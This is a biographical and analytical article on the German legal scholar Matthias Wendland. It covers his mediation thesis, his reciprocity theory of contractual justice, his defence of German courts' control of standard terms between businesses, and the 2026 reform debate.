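# Matthias Wendland: career and work in contract law and the law of artificial intelligence

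## Education, academic posts and present roles

Matthias Wendland (born 1975) is a German scholar of private law, which includes contract law and liability for harm. He is Professor of Civil Law and the Law of Digital Transformation at the University of Oldenburg in Germany, where he is also Vice-President for Digitalisation. He previously held a chair at the University of Graz in Austria.

Most of Wendland's publications concern German contract law. Its central statute, the German Civil Code (BGB), has been in force since 1900 and leaves people largely free to agree on whatever terms they like. It is stricter about standard terms (AGB in German), which one side drafts in advance for many contracts and presents to the other, like the small print of a car rental. Courts can strike down such terms if they disadvantage the other side unreasonably, a power lawyers call content control. A main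 subject of Wendland's 2019 monograph is how far this power should extend when both sides are businesses. His work on artificial intelligence (AI) came later, and the published record on it is much smaller.

### Training in Europe and Massachusetts

Wendland studied law at the Humboldt University of Berlin and the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium. His role at the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy, a graduate school of international affairs in Massachusetts, is unclear. The University of Oldenburg lists Fletcher among his places of study in its profile *Prof Dr Matthias Wendland LL.M. (Harvard)*, but refers to academic posts there on its page *Vice-President for Digitalisation*. The author notes in his two monographs do not mention Fletcher.

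According to the author note in his 2019 book *Vertragsfreiheit und Vertragsgerechtigkeit* ("freedom of contract and contractual justice"), Wendland studied for his master's degree at Harvard Law School in 2005–2006. In 2006–2007 he was a visiting researcher at the law school and a teaching fellow in Harvard's Government Department.

He also worked as a court mediator at the Quincy District Court, just south of Boston. A mediator helps the parties negotiate but cannot impose a result. The university gives no year for this work, but it probably dates from his time at Harvard. In the foreword to *Mediation und Zivilprozess* (2017), Wendland describes his Harvard years as his introduction to mediation and names as his mentor Frank Sander, a Harvard law professor and a pioneer of the American movement for settling disputes out of court. The two worked together on a project called the Mediation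 Receptivity Index. Wendland also thanks Robert Bordone and Bruce Patton of Harvard's Program on Negotiation, a research and teaching centre. Patton is a co-author of *Getting to Yes*, the best-known book on negotiation based on the parties' interests.

After working at an international commercial law firm, Wendland moved to academic work at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München (LMU). Horst Eidenmüller, a law professor who had written on mediation in business, brought him there and suggested the line of research that became his doctorate.

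### The doctoral thesis on mediation

The Munich law faculty accepted the thesis in the summer of 2015. Beate Gsell supervised it and Peter Kindler wrote the second assessment. By Wendland's account, both thought it also met the standard for a habilitation. This qualification follows the doctorate, usually involves a second large monograph, and traditionally leads to a law chair in German-speaking countries. Wendland considered submitting the thesis as a habilitation but decided against it because a second book, already under way, raised more basic questions. Mohr Siebeck published the thesis in 2017, at nearly 1,100 pages.

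It deals with how mediation relates to the civil trial. A trial is in principle public, formal and adversarial, and it ends when a judge imposes a decision based on statutory claims. Mediation is confidential, informal and cooperative, and the parties decide the outcome themselves. These principles conflict when courts start to offer mediation. German courts had tried this in pilot projects, and a Mediation Act followed in 2012, but legal scholars had paid little attention to how the two procedures fit together. Wendland asked whether the rules of one could apply to the other, what role substantive law should play in mediation, and how a case should pass between them.

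Wendland deliberately defines mediation broadly, as a negotiation between parties with the help of a neutral third person. The German Mediation Act also includes confidentiality and voluntary participation in its definition, but Wendland treats these as principles for running the procedure. This lets him compare many kinds of dispute resolution within one scheme.

The argument for mediation begins with how a trial changes a quarrel. The parties have to translate their quarrel into legal claims, and whatever does not fit a claim tends to drop out. They then fight over the claims, which may have little to do with the original quarrel. Wendland calls this second dispute a metaconflict. The court looks at what happened in the past, although the parties may need to settle how they will deal with each other in future, and it often has to decide entirely in favour of one side. Lawyers do most of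 the talking, and the fixed roles of claimant and defendant can make both sides even less willing to compromise.

On this view, mediation can address the interests behind the parties' claims. Wendland uses a standard example from negotiation teaching, in which two people quarrel over an orange. If one wants the juice and the other the peel, cutting the orange in half wastes part of it for both, while asking why each wants it lets both get all they need. When interests differ in this way, cooperation creates value that would be lost in a judgment for one side. The example is less helpful when both people simply want the same sum of money.

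The thesis is distinctive for moving from negotiation technique to philosophy. Wendland ties mediation to the golden rule, the precept that people should treat others as they would wish to be treated. He spends about forty pages on it, drawing on Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative and the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral judgement. The connecting idea is an exchange of roles, in which each party considers the dispute from the other's position, making a fair settlement easier to find. He also sets mediation against the older division of justice, from Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, into fairness in exchange and fairness in distribution. The golden rule is also central to his later theory of contract.

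He uses this material to build what he calls a general theory of conflict treatment, a set of principles for matching disputes to procedures. The theory draws on two American models. The first is the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's view that each way of ordering human affairs has its own inner structure and works badly when people use it for problems that don't fit that structure. A trial suits a question on which two sides can present proofs and arguments, but is much less suitable for a dispute in which every point depends on all the others. The second is Sander's "multi-door courthouse", a court that examines each incoming dispute and sends it to whichever of mediation, arbitration or trial suits it.

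Wendland concludes that a legal system should offer several procedures and keep their roles separate. If a mediator may later become the judge, a party has good reason to withhold the confidential information that mediation needs. The choice of procedure should depend on what the parties and the public need from it, and on whether it suits the dispute. He ranks mediation first, with trial as the fallback.

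That last principle seems to conflict with the foreword, where he calls the book a passionate plea for the civil trial as well as for mediation. He also writes in the introduction that mediation has only a limited field of use and that the trial has an irreplaceable function. The positions fit together if "first" refers to sequence, so that people try to settle before they litigate and the court remains for cases in which settlement fails or would be the wrong outcome. He takes seriously the cases in which settlement would be wrong. His long chapter on the functions of each procedure opens with the debate over the American scholar Owen Fiss, who objected that courts exist to state and enforce public values and that a private settlement leaves those values unstated. Wendland counts the development and uniformity of the law among the interests relevant to choosing a procedure.

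Unequal bargaining power is a harder problem for any theory that prefers agreement to judgment, since a weaker party may agree to a bad deal. Wendland responds by giving the mediator limited duties to inform the parties and to intervene when one side lacks knowledge or power. These duties restore some outside control to a procedure whose appeal is that the parties control it. His second book addresses much the same problem in contract law.

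Wendland's method is mainly doctrinal, meaning that he works out concepts and orders rules into a system. He also draws on legal history, philosophy, sociology, comparison with the United States and existing studies of court mediation programmes. The evidence for some of his broader claims is uneven. In the introduction, he cites handbooks and textbooks, not measured outcomes, for the claim that alternative procedures are faster and usually give better and more lasting solutions. His case for putting mediation first depends a good deal on this claim, though his case that trials have built-in limits does not.

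According to the University of Oldenburg, the thesis won the Munich law faculty's prize and the doctoral prize of the Munich Law Society. Rolf Stürner, a leading scholar of civil procedure who had called for a systematic treatment of the subject, included the book in the series he edits. These are marks of esteem, though both prizes came from Wendland's own city and one from his own faculty. Published reviews of the book are hard to find, so its influence on other scholars is hard to judge.

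### The habilitation

LMU accepted Wendland's second large work as a habilitation thesis in the winter semester of 2016/2017. Kindler, whom Wendland describes as his academic teacher, wrote the first assessment and Stephan Lorenz the second. Wendland published the thesis in 2019 as a monograph on freedom of contract, in which he applies the ideas of his mediation thesis to contract theory.

A habilitation comes with the *venia legendi*, a formal authorisation to teach particular subjects at a university. Wendland's covers civil law, civil procedure, private international law (the rules that determine which country's law applies to a cross-border case), comparative law, legal philosophy and the sociology of law. The University of Oldenburg calls the combination rare and links it to his later interest in AI ethics and in the effects of digital technology on society. None of the subjects is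 technology law as such, and he came to AI as a private lawyer with a strong leaning towards theory.

### From Graz to Oldenburg

The years just after the habilitation are poorly documented. Wendland signed the foreword to the mediation book in Passau, a Bavarian university town, in November 2017 and thanked a "Passau team" for help with the index. He signed the foreword to the second book in Munich in January 2019. He named no post in either city and did not mention Graz, so the Graz appointment probably came after January 2019, but its exact date is not established.

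Sources give different titles for Wendland's chair at Graz. The University of Oldenburg's announcement, *Matthias Wendland appointed*, calls him the former Professor of Civil Law, Business Law and Information and Data Law. The University of Graz used "Law and Business Innovation" when it profiled him as its researcher of the month for January, with no year given. The book site Lesehits, a weaker source, gives a third version in its author entry *Matthias Wendland*: business law, the law of artificial intelligence and data protection law, at the institute for corporate and international business law. These could be translations and short forms of one title, or the title may have changed while he was there. All three point to a chair that combined business law with digital subjects, and by the time of the Graz profile he was working with bioinformaticians on AI in medicine.

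Wendland's move to Oldenburg is hard to date because the university's announcement is undated. He leads the legal strand of OpenWebSearch.eu, a European project to build a public index of the web. The project's *Project LISA* page, also undated, describes him as a professor at Oldenburg and head of the Digital Law Hub at Graz. He may have kept the Graz role for a time after changing chairs, or the project may not have updated that part of his biography. Lesehits still lists him as a professor at Graz, in an entry beside a volume on "smart regulation". Author notes are often out of date, so this entry is not evidence that he held both chairs at once.

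He also heads the master's programme in information law at Oldenburg. He has served as University Ombudsman, an office that usually handles questions of good research practice at German universities, and was a member of the university's centre for AI methods and data science. The university lists him as Vice-President for Digitalisation, but his start date is not established.

### The present chair

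He has continued to work on civil procedure. In 2025 he published a commentary of more than 120 pages on sections 1067 to 1120 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, according to the University of Oldenburg's page *Chair of Civil Law and the Law of Digital Transformation*. The commentary is part of Wieczorek/Schütze, a fourteen-volume work for courts and practitioners by 33 authors. In a German legal commentary, the author explains provision by provision how courts should apply a statute, which leaves much less room for theory than a thesis does.

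These sections connect German courts with the procedural law of the European Union. They cover taking evidence in another member state, serving documents across borders, small claims, legal aid and enforcing foreign judgments. Under the European enforcement order, for example, a creditor whose claim the debtor has not contested can have the judgment certified at home and enforced in another member state, without first asking a court there to declare it enforceable. German law must still specify which authority issues the certificate and how a debtor can resist enforcement, and Wendland explains rules of this kind. He also writes on standard terms for Staudinger, a large commentary on the BGB.

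The chair's current research is mostly on digital topics, including the governance of AI, data protection, digital courts and public administration, and open web search. Its main facility is the Digital Transformation Lab, which the University of Oldenburg describes as a testbed for AI governance. The lab is meant to provide a secure setting, under the responsibility of an institution, for developing AI applications, digital procedures and rules for their use, and for assessing them legally. A legal problem is easier to fix at that stage than after a hospital or an authority already relies on the system. The university explains the lab's purpose on the chair's page but reports no trials or results from it.

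The chair's partners include CERN (the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva), the German Aerospace Centre and the Leibniz computing centre near Munich. In Vienna it works with Fraunhofer Austria, an applied research organisation, and the Vienna University of Economics and Business. The chair's university does not specify what each partner contributes, but in October 2024 the Leibniz centre hosted a symposium on open web search, where Wendland and his team presented their legal work on the European index.

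## Freedom of contract and contractual justice

In his 2019 monograph, Wendland rejects the view that two people who freely agree on a contract cannot make an unjust one, and that a court therefore has no reason to change its terms. This view follows from the maxim *volenti non fit iniuria* (a person who consents suffers no injustice), with which he opens the book. He spends the first part working out what makes a contract just.

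Lawyers gave the maxim *volenti non fit iniuria* ("no wrong is done to someone who consents") its present form only in the nineteenth century. They adapted it from a passage by the Roman jurist Ulpian about a man who sells someone else's son with the son's agreement. The father can sue for the affront, but the son cannot because he agreed. *Iniuria* here means an affront to a person, not injustice in general, so Wendland denies that the passage supports any broad principle about contracts.

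He also argues from current law. German courts refuse to enforce contracts that offend good morals, and consumers can withdraw from insurance policies they have signed. The law releases people from such agreements because the terms are unacceptable or because the people had too little real choice. A defender of the maxim can reply that someone without a real choice never truly consented. The publisher's English summary of Wendland's book allows for this reply, since it frames the question as whether the maxim still applies under conditions of "watered down freedom".

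Wendland argues that freedom of contract exists to serve justice. He cites Thomas Aquinas for the idea that true freedom lies in doing good, and notes that the Roman jurists began their accounts of law with justice, not consent. He reasons that because law as a whole aims at justice, it upholds only contracts that are just.

Phillip Hellwege, a law professor at Augsburg who reviewed the book in 2021, does not accept this step, because a legal system can aim at justice without requiring every contract to do so. He also complains that Wendland never discusses the danger of making freedom of contract serve justice, however justice is defined. He finds the relationship between the two unclear, since Wendland first treats justice as part of the very concept of freedom of contract and later as a force acting on it from outside. If justice comes from outside, a judge has to weigh it against the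 parties' choice, which is unnecessary if justice is part of the concept, because an unfair contract was then never a proper use of freedom.

### Schmidt-Rimpler's guarantee of correctness

Wendland builds on a theory that Walter Schmidt-Rimpler, a German scholar of private law, published in 1941. In *Die Richtigkeitsgewähr des Tarifvertrags*, a study of the theory's use in collective labour agreements, Krämer (2015) explains that Schmidt-Rimpler thought a legal system should recognise only arrangements that promise a right result. He therefore had to show why private contracts meet this test even though each party looks after its own interests and no official checks the outcome.

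His answer is that each party has a veto. A term that treats one side badly takes effect only if that side agrees, and people do not normally agree to what harms them. Each side has to make concessions until the other finds the deal acceptable, so the result tends to be fair to both even if neither cares about fairness. Lawyers call this the guarantee of correctness. It depends on each party understanding the deal and being in a position to refuse it.

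Suppose Anna is selling a cargo bike and would accept any price above €2,000, while Ben would pay up to €3,000. Anna would refuse €1,500, and Ben would refuse €3,500. If they agree on €2,900, both consider themselves better off, though Anna gets most of the gain. On Schmidt-Rimpler's theory, a court has no reason to ask whether Ben should have paid less, provided he could have refused the deal.

The theory's purpose has changed since 1941. The German constitution now protects freedom of contract, so lawyers no longer need a theory to justify contracts in general. Krämer says they now use the theory mainly to decide when the state, and especially a court, should leave a contract alone. Several scholars have also proposed weaker versions. Franz Bydlinski made correctness one of several grounds for enforcing contracts, Manfred Wolf spoke of a mere chance of correctness, and Claus-Wilhelm Canaris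 thought bargaining rules out only gross injustice. Werner Flume rejected the idea altogether because he based contract on self-determination. According to Krämer, hardly anyone now disputes that a great many individual contracts, probably most, offer no correctness in Schmidt-Rimpler's sense.

In the preface, Wendland gives three reasons for revising the theory. Courts and legislators increasingly look beyond formal agreement to the actual fairness of contracts. Behavioural economics, which studies how people really make decisions, has cast doubt on how well people judge their own interests. Research on negotiation has shown that how people bargain affects what they can achieve, and legal scholars have hardly considered what this means for contract theory.

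He thinks the main weakness of Schmidt-Rimpler's theory is its subjective standard of justice, under which a deal is right if the parties think it is. If Anna had first asked for €4,000, the figure might have raised Ben's idea of what the bike was worth, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Ben would still have his veto but would use it badly, and the mistake is hard to identify under a theory that relies on his own valuation.

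In *Freedom of Contract*, an encyclopedia article on European private law, Unberath (2012) criticises Schmidt-Rimpler from the opposite side. Unberath distinguishes procedural theories, which are based on whether both parties could decide freely, from substantive ones, which are based on whether the terms themselves are acceptable. He counts Schmidt-Rimpler's theory as substantive because it starts with the bargaining process but ends by exposing the terms to unlimited outside control. Wendland's revision goes further in this direction, so Unberath's criticism applies more strongly to it.

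### The purpose of a contract

Wendland calls his theory the reciprocity model oriented to the purpose of the contract. Its first premise is that the purpose of a contract is for people to develop their personalities by reaching a balance of interests that is both self-determined and just. A contract fails this standard if one party dictates it, or if it ignores one side's interests even though both chose it.

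Wendland takes his standard for a just balance largely from Aristotle's and Aquinas's idea of fairness in exchange, that each side should give roughly as much value as it gets. He also adopts the idea that a contract should benefit both parties, and examines the old doctrine of the just price. He draws as well on Aquinas's notion of the common good, from which he derives duties to consider and even promote the other party's interests.

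A rule of equivalence is hard to apply without deciding what things are worth. Older European law addressed this with *laesio enormis*, which let a party challenge a sale if the price was less than half the true value. Unberath notes that the Austrian civil code still has such a rule, while the BGB, as first enacted, did not. The BGB's usury provision required both a gross mismatch and exploitation of the weaker party's distress or inexperience. German courts later began to presume such exploitation in some very lopsided deals. Wendland treats this case law as the return of *laesio enormis*. It gives his premise some support in German law, although a presumption of exploitation falls short of a general duty to trade at fair value.

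### Taking the other side's perspective

The second premise is about how the parties reach a just balance. Schmidt-Rimpler expected this balance to come from two self-interested people checking each other. Wendland instead makes the golden rule central, as he had in his mediation thesis. Each party must look at the deal from the other's position and act accordingly, and only a result reached this way counts as just.

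He supports the premise with three bodies of research:

- The Harvard method is the cooperative, interest-based approach to negotiation in *Getting to Yes*. Wendland argues that the golden rule is its core.
- From behavioural economics he takes evidence that people misjudge situations, as well as experiments suggesting that they are not the purely selfish calculators of older economic models. The first finding makes looking at a deal from the other side useful, and the second makes it more realistic to expect.
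- In Wendland's account, the highest of Kohlberg's six stages of moral judgement involves a complete exchange of roles among everyone affected, and so amounts to a mature use of the golden rule.

Hellwege mainly objects that facts about successful negotiation do not yield a legal norm. Even if cooperative negotiators get more efficient results, it does not follow that the law should treat cooperation as the only right way to make a contract. He also doubts that lessons about settling disputes well can simply be applied to deciding when courts should strike down contract terms.

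Wendland could partly defend his argument by using the research only to show that people can follow his norm, which comes primarily from philosophy. He would then avoid deriving a norm from facts, but his argument would rest entirely on the golden rule, and he would still have to show that German contract law contains such a rule.

Hellwege thinks Wendland fails to do so. Schmidt-Rimpler could point to the BGB itself, whose drafters assumed that parties negotiate their contracts and accepted the negotiated outcome as right for them. Wendland points to the provisions on good morals, good faith and standard terms, and to a recurring phrase in judgments of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which expects a business that drafts standard terms to take its customers' interests into account. Hellwege considers this too little. The provisions limit how far a party may pursue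 its own advantage, but that is less than a duty to consider the deal from the other party's point of view.

Unberath's account of the BGB supports the same conclusion. In its original form, the code dealt mainly with whether a party had legal capacity and had agreed without mistake, deception or duress. It left help for the weak largely to public law and the welfare state.

Wendland describes the original BGB as formal and liberal, and argues that later laws and judgments made private law more concerned with substance. Hellwege considers this account out of date because it leaves out what courts were already doing around 1900, the special statutes that accompanied the code, and an important 2003 article by the legal historian Joachim Rückert. The correction might help Wendland's argument slightly, since a legal system in which fairness mattered from the start would fit his model better.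 In the second part of the book, Wendland himself describes how nineteenth-century courts, administrators and legislators controlled standard terms.

### Equal bargaining power and the role of courts

The third premise is that the parties need roughly equal bargaining power. Wendland bases it on human dignity and equality, but also on incentives. If Ben can easily buy another bike, Anna has a practical reason to find out what he needs, but if he has no alternative, she has only a moral one.

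He distinguishes several kinds of weakness, including lack of money and emotional pressure. The best-known German example is a 1993 decision of the Federal Constitutional Court about relatives who had guaranteed family members' debts on terms that could ruin them. The court told the civil courts to examine whether a contract that seriously disadvantages one side resulted from unequal bargaining power. Unberath considered this well-intentioned paternalism, which shifts responsibility from individuals to the state. English judges dealt with similar guarantees by asking whether the relative had decided freely, without any general test of bargaining power.

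Krämer argues that nobody can establish directly that two parties are substantively equal, and considers whether lawyers can approximate this by looking at typical kinds of contract. Wendland also relies on typical cases in his fourth premise, which allows content control by the courts only where a typical imbalance of power means that bargaining regularly fails to produce a fair result.

Wendland sets this restriction because he normally gives priority to the parties' formal freedom to agree on what they like. He also considers legal certainty, including whether one side deserves protection because it relied on the contract. A court should therefore look at both the imbalance and the terms before it intervenes. His leading example is standard terms, because anyone faced with ready-made terms is in a weak position, whatever their size or expertise. He calls this situational inferiority, and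 in the second part of the book he applies the concept to contracts between businesses.

The two theories differ on the sale of the bike. Suppose Anna knows that Ben needs a bike by Friday for a street market, so she holds out for €2,900. Ben could hire one instead, so he can still refuse. Schmidt-Rimpler would accept the price. Under Wendland's model, Anna should ask whether she would find her conduct fair if she were in Ben's place. She might then charge €2,500 and deliver on Thursday, perhaps in return for cash she needs before the weekend. If she insists on €2,900, she falls short of the model, but a court would normally uphold the sale because there is no typical imbalance between two private bargainers.

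Now suppose Ben buys from a large dealer whose printed terms exclude liability for a faulty battery. He compares prices but does not negotiate the small print, and the dealer would not change it for him. Both theories now support control of that term, because Ben's veto no longer affects it and the dealer had no need to consider his interests.

### Why control only standard terms?

Hellwege asks why, on Wendland's theory, a court should treat the two sales differently. If a contract is defective whenever the parties fail to bargain according to the golden rule, Anna's individually negotiated sale is defective too, and the theory gives no reason to limit control to standard terms.

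He supports the point with Wendland's own figures. Wendland writes that people usually pass through Kohlberg's highest stage between the ages of 13 and 16, but that only 5% of the American adults in Kohlberg's research reached it. Wendland nevertheless concludes that the law can expect this level of judgement from adults, since it can expect it even from teenagers. The two claims about who reaches the stage are hard to reconcile, and the 5% figure undermines his conclusion.

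If 5% of people reach the required stage and contracting parties pair up at random, both parties have reached it in 0.25% of contracts (5% × 5%), or one in 400. By this count, the other 99.75% lack the guarantee of correctness and should be open to control. Random pairing is a simplification, but even if those 5% dealt only with each other, and everyone made the same number of contracts, 95% of contracts would still lack the guarantee.

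The restriction to typical power imbalances partly answers this. A theory can set a demanding ideal for the parties and a much less demanding standard for courts to enforce, just as many lies are immoral but no court will punish them. Because Wendland values formal freedom and legal certainty, he has a reason to leave most imperfect contracts alone and does not have to accept that courts should review nearly all of them.

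It does not answer Hellwege's deeper point. Wendland says that courts should step in where an imbalance causes bargaining to fail, which implies that bargaining usually works elsewhere. If 95% of people cannot bargain in the required way, bargaining usually fails elsewhere too, and situational inferiority no longer explains what is special about standard terms. Schmidt-Rimpler's theory has a milder form of this problem, because few contracts meet its conditions, but it does not require moral maturity from the parties.

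In a more modest version of the model, Wendland could avoid the arithmetic by asking only whether the terms would be acceptable from the other side's position, not how either party reasoned. Two selfish people can pass that test, for instance because competition keeps the price reasonable. This version would also explain why standard terms are special. Anna and Ben can each defend their own interests, but a company drafts standard terms without the customer present, so the law has reason to make it consider the customer's interests. Unberath offers an even simpler explanation, that customers often cannot practicably read long printed terms before they sign. Neither explanation needs Kohlberg's stages, and both are closer to Schmidt-Rimpler's idea of a veto that has stopped working than to a general duty of reciprocity.

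Hellwege thought the book lacked a step connecting the abstract model to the law of standard terms, and read its two parts as separate works. He still found the model intriguing and hoped Wendland would present it again. A later restatement that addresses his objections is hard to find, as are other published reviews of the theory.

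## Standard terms in contracts between businesses

In the second part of the 2019 monograph, Wendland defends how German courts treat standard terms in contracts between businesses, such as a supplier's delivery terms or a buyer's purchasing conditions. The courts can strike down these terms, and many lawyers and industry associations think they do so too readily.

This power is older than the statute that now governs it. The Reichsgericht, Germany's highest civil court until 1945, intervened when monopolists dictated terms. The Federal Court of Justice later began to review whether standard terms were reasonable in general, without distinguishing between consumers and businesses. In 1974 the German Jurists' Forum, a congress of lawyers that debates law reform, voted for control of standard terms between businesses too. The legislature then widened a planned consumer protection law into the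 Standard Terms Act of 1976, which covered both groups. The rules have been part of the BGB since 2002.

### How courts test a clause

A court first asks whether the clause is a standard term under section 305 of the BGB. The drafter must have meant it for many contracts, though intending to use it three times is usually enough.

The court then asks whether the parties negotiated the clause individually, because negotiated clauses are exempt from content control. The Federal Court of Justice reads this exception narrowly. The company that drafted the clause must have seriously offered to change its substance, and the other side must have had a real chance to influence it. Explaining or discussing the clause is not enough. If the wording stayed the same, the company will find it hard to prove that the clause was negotiated.

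If the clause is a standard term and the parties did not negotiate it, the court applies section 307, under which a clause is void if it unreasonably disadvantages the other party, contrary to good faith. To decide this, the court mainly compares the clause with the statutory rule that would apply without it.

Sections 308 and 309 add lists of clauses prohibited in consumer contracts. Under section 310, most of these prohibitions do not apply between businesses, but section 307 still does, and courts must take proper account of commercial customs and practices. The Federal Court of Justice nevertheless treats a clause on the consumer lists as probably unreasonable between businesses too, unless the particular needs of commerce justify it. Much of the dispute is about this presumption and the narrow reading of "negotiated".

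### A supplier's cap on liability

Suppose a machine builder sells a packaging line to a food company for €400,000. Its printed terms limit its liability, whatever the cause, to 10% of the price, or €40,000. The food company's buyer objects. The builder refuses to change the cap but takes €5,000 off the price, and they sign. A technician then sets up the line carelessly, and the food company loses €300,000 in production.

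The cap is a standard term because the builder uses it with all its customers. The parties discussed it, but the builder never offered to change it. A discount does not normally turn an unchanged clause into a negotiated one. Critics complain that courts take too little account of such package deals.

Section 309 bars companies from using standard terms to limit their liability to consumers for gross negligence, or for injuries caused by any negligence. The builder's cap makes no exception for either, so it is probably unreasonable in a business contract too. The Federal Court of Justice has struck down similarly broad clauses between businesses.

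The court will treat the whole clause as invalid rather than narrow the cap to what the law allows. The statutory rule then applies, which sets no upper limit on liability. The builder therefore owes €300,000 instead of €40,000, even if the technician was only slightly careless and a narrower clause might have limited liability for the mistake.

Better drafting only partly solves the problem. The builder can state that the cap does not apply to intent, gross negligence or injury. But when the builder breaches one of the most important duties under the contract, courts expect the cap to cover the foreseeable loss typical of such contracts, even if the builder was only slightly negligent. For a machine that can stop a factory, this loss may be far more than €40,000. A supplier therefore cannot easily use standard terms to limit its maximum loss to a fixed figure.

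Courts can be strict with standard terms between businesses. The law firm Noerr's *Update Commercial 2026* (2026) describes a March 2024 ruling in which the Munich Higher Regional Court struck down an entire clause under which claims expired 13 months after the claimant learned of them, and after four years at the latest. The clause exempted claims for which the law prescribes a longer period, but did not expressly mention intentional breaches. The court held that this general exemption was not clear enough and could not save the clause.

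### The case for reform

Critics argue that this case law takes away companies' freedom of contract. In 2006 the legal scholar Klaus Peter Berger warned of a "farewell to private autonomy" in business dealings. If two companies with lawyers agree on a liability cap and adjust the price for it, a court that later removes the cap gives the buyer protection it didn't pay for.

They also say that the presumption contradicts section 310, which makes most of the consumer lists inapplicable between businesses, because the Federal Court of Justice reintroduces those lists through section 307. On this view, businesses need less protection than consumers, so a listed clause should not create a presumption against the supplier.

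The law firm CMS argues in *Reform of law on general terms and conditions for large corporations* that case-by-case assessment has made the case law difficult to interpret, creating major risks for liability limits and contractual penalties in project contracts. The complaint about liability limits has some empirical support. Wendland cites a study by Leuschner, completed in 2014, which found that caps in standard terms often fail the Federal Court's test.

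The critics fear that companies will choose foreign law instead, especially Swiss law. Swiss law also bars a party from excluding liability for gross negligence in advance, but it has no comparable general review of standard terms between businesses. A German supplier may therefore have a better chance of enforcing a cap on liability for ordinary negligence under Swiss law.

### Wendland's defence of the courts

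Wendland replies that the control of standard terms addresses situational inferiority, regardless of how weak or inexperienced the customer is. The customer often knows less about the terms than the company that wrote them, and the company is usually unwilling to change them. A business customer can be in the same position.

Wendland concludes that businesses need no less protection against standard terms than anyone else. He considers several reasons why they might need less, including experience, commercial skill, and the ability to insure against a risk or allow for it in their prices. In the example, experience helps the food company understand the cap but does not make the builder change it. The company can allow for the risk in its prices only if it noticed the clause and its competitors face similar costs. Some businesses also depend on a few powerful suppliers or customers. Wendland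 rejects any further distinction between businesses, for instance by size or financial strength.

His account of situational inferiority differs from the usual economic justification for content control, which is based on the cost of reading. A company ordering €200 worth of spare parts has good reason not to pay a lawyer €300 to check the terms. Suppliers then gain nothing by offering better terms, so bad terms, which are cheaper for them, replace good ones. The economist George Akerlof described a similar decline in the market for used cars, where buyers cannot tell good cars from bad.

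Wendland objects that people rarely make such calculations, and that the theory gives courts no standard for deciding which terms are unreasonable. It also doesn't explain why terms are controlled when reading them takes little time or money compared with the value of the contract. A driver can read a one-sentence notice in a car park in seconds, and a lawyer's fee is small compared with the price of a €400,000 machine. In both cases the customer may fully understand the term and still be unable to change it.

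The last objection holds only if one theory has to justify all the rules. Hellwege points out that Wendland wants a single model and does not consider whether different parts of sections 305 to 310 could have different justifications. For example, the effort of reading the small print could justify controlling it in minor purchases, while unequal bargaining power could justify control elsewhere. Large deals between well-advised companies might then need weaker control, which is much of what the reformers want.

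Wendland defends the narrow reading of "negotiated" mainly on the basis of the rules' purpose, but also draws on the wording, history and context of section 305. He argues that control becomes unnecessary only if the clause was open to change and the drafter was willing to change it. Some reformers would count any genuine discussion of a clause as negotiation. On that test, the food company's objection to the cap could be enough to make the cap binding, even though the builder never changed its position. Wendland also rejects proposals to exempt contracts above a certain value.

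He denies that the presumption taken from the consumer lists means that courts treat businesses and consumers alike. In his reading of the cases, courts consider the needs of commerce, and clauses often fail because companies use them to shift risks onto their customers. This fits the builder's cap, which leaves the food company with most of the loss. It fits the Munich case less well, because the clause failed for lack of an express exception, and the company lost its shorter time limit for all other claims too.

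Wendland thinks the critics overstate the attraction of Swiss law and ignore the debate in Switzerland itself. The Swiss government's original draft for a 2012 reform was modelled on German law and would have protected business customers too, but the final version covered only consumers. Even if the parties choose Swiss law, a German court will still apply the mandatory German rules when the contract has no real connection with another country.

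Businesses may also be able to avoid the German rules on standard terms through arbitration. In January 2025 the Federal Court of Justice considered a construction contract whose parties had chosen German law but excluded these rules. According to Noerr, the court held that the arbitration clause was valid even if the exclusion was not, and did not clearly reject such exclusions in arbitration. A state court can still refuse to enforce an award that violates fundamental principles of German law.

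Wendland also cites rules that Germany added to section 308 in 2014, when it implemented an EU directive on late payment. These rules apply directly between businesses. Under one of them, a period of more than 15 days for inspecting and accepting goods or services is unreasonable in case of doubt, although the directive allowed 30. Wendland takes this as recognition that businesses, especially small and medium-sized ones, need protection from standard terms. The rule is good evidence that smaller firms waiting for payment need such protection, but it is little evidence that a large company needs protection from a liability cap in a contract with another large company.

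Wendland concludes that the existing rules are sound and that no new statute is needed. Hellwege found nothing lacking in this part of the book and expected it to have a lasting influence on the debate. He criticised its weak connection to the first part, but that has one advantage, since a reader can reject the reciprocity model and still accept that companies often face terms they cannot change.

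### The reform debate in 2026

Reformers have had one limited success, the Future Financing Act of 2023, which lifted content control for certain financial contracts between businesses. According to Volk (2026), in *Reformbedürftigkeit des AGB-Rechts im unternehmerischen Geschäftsverkehr*, calls for change had grown after the Federal Court of Justice struck down processing fees in business loans and ruled against Postbank, a large retail bank.

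The coalition agreement of 2025 goes further and promises that large corporations will be able to rely more on the clauses they agree with each other, partly to make German law more attractive. In February 2026 Noerr reported that there was still no specific legislative proposal. A previous coalition had promised in 2018 to review the law, but that promise led to no change in the law.

Industry associations disagree about whether to loosen the rules. In *Flexibilisierung des AGB-Rechts im unternehmerischen Geschäftsverkehr* (2024, updated June 2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, the engineering association VDMA calls for looser rules to stop companies from turning to foreign law. On its page *GTC reform*, it says the present rules burden smaller exporters and start-ups. The builders' association BVMB opposes looser rules in *Beibehaltung der §§ 305ff. BGB in der aktuell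 geltenden Fassung bzgl. Justizstandort-Stärkungsgesetz* (2024), and has campaigned with about 40 other associations for more than ten years to keep the law as it is. The steel and metal processors' association WSM, in *Recht der Allgemeinen Geschäftsbedingungen im unternehmerischen Rechtsverkehr erhalten* (2024), opposes any reduction in protection for companies that accept other companies' terms.

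A reform limited to contracts between large corporations would preserve small firms' protection, but would do little for the smaller exporters VDMA mentions. It would also conflict with Wendland's view that company size should not matter. His argument is weakest for contracts between large corporations, because a large corporation can usually afford to have its lawyers read the terms and may have enough bargaining power to change them.

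### The Staudinger commentary and digital consumer contracts

Wendland continues this work in his commentary on standard terms in Staudinger. The University of Oldenburg dates the latest edition to 2025 and says that one focus is the effect of the new rules on digital consumer contracts. He also wrote the overview of standard terms law in the 2024 edition of *Eckpfeiler des Zivilrechts*, a Staudinger volume on the main areas of private law. Another of his Staudinger contributions covers international contracts, including clauses that choose the applicable law or the court, which matter in the debate about Swiss law.

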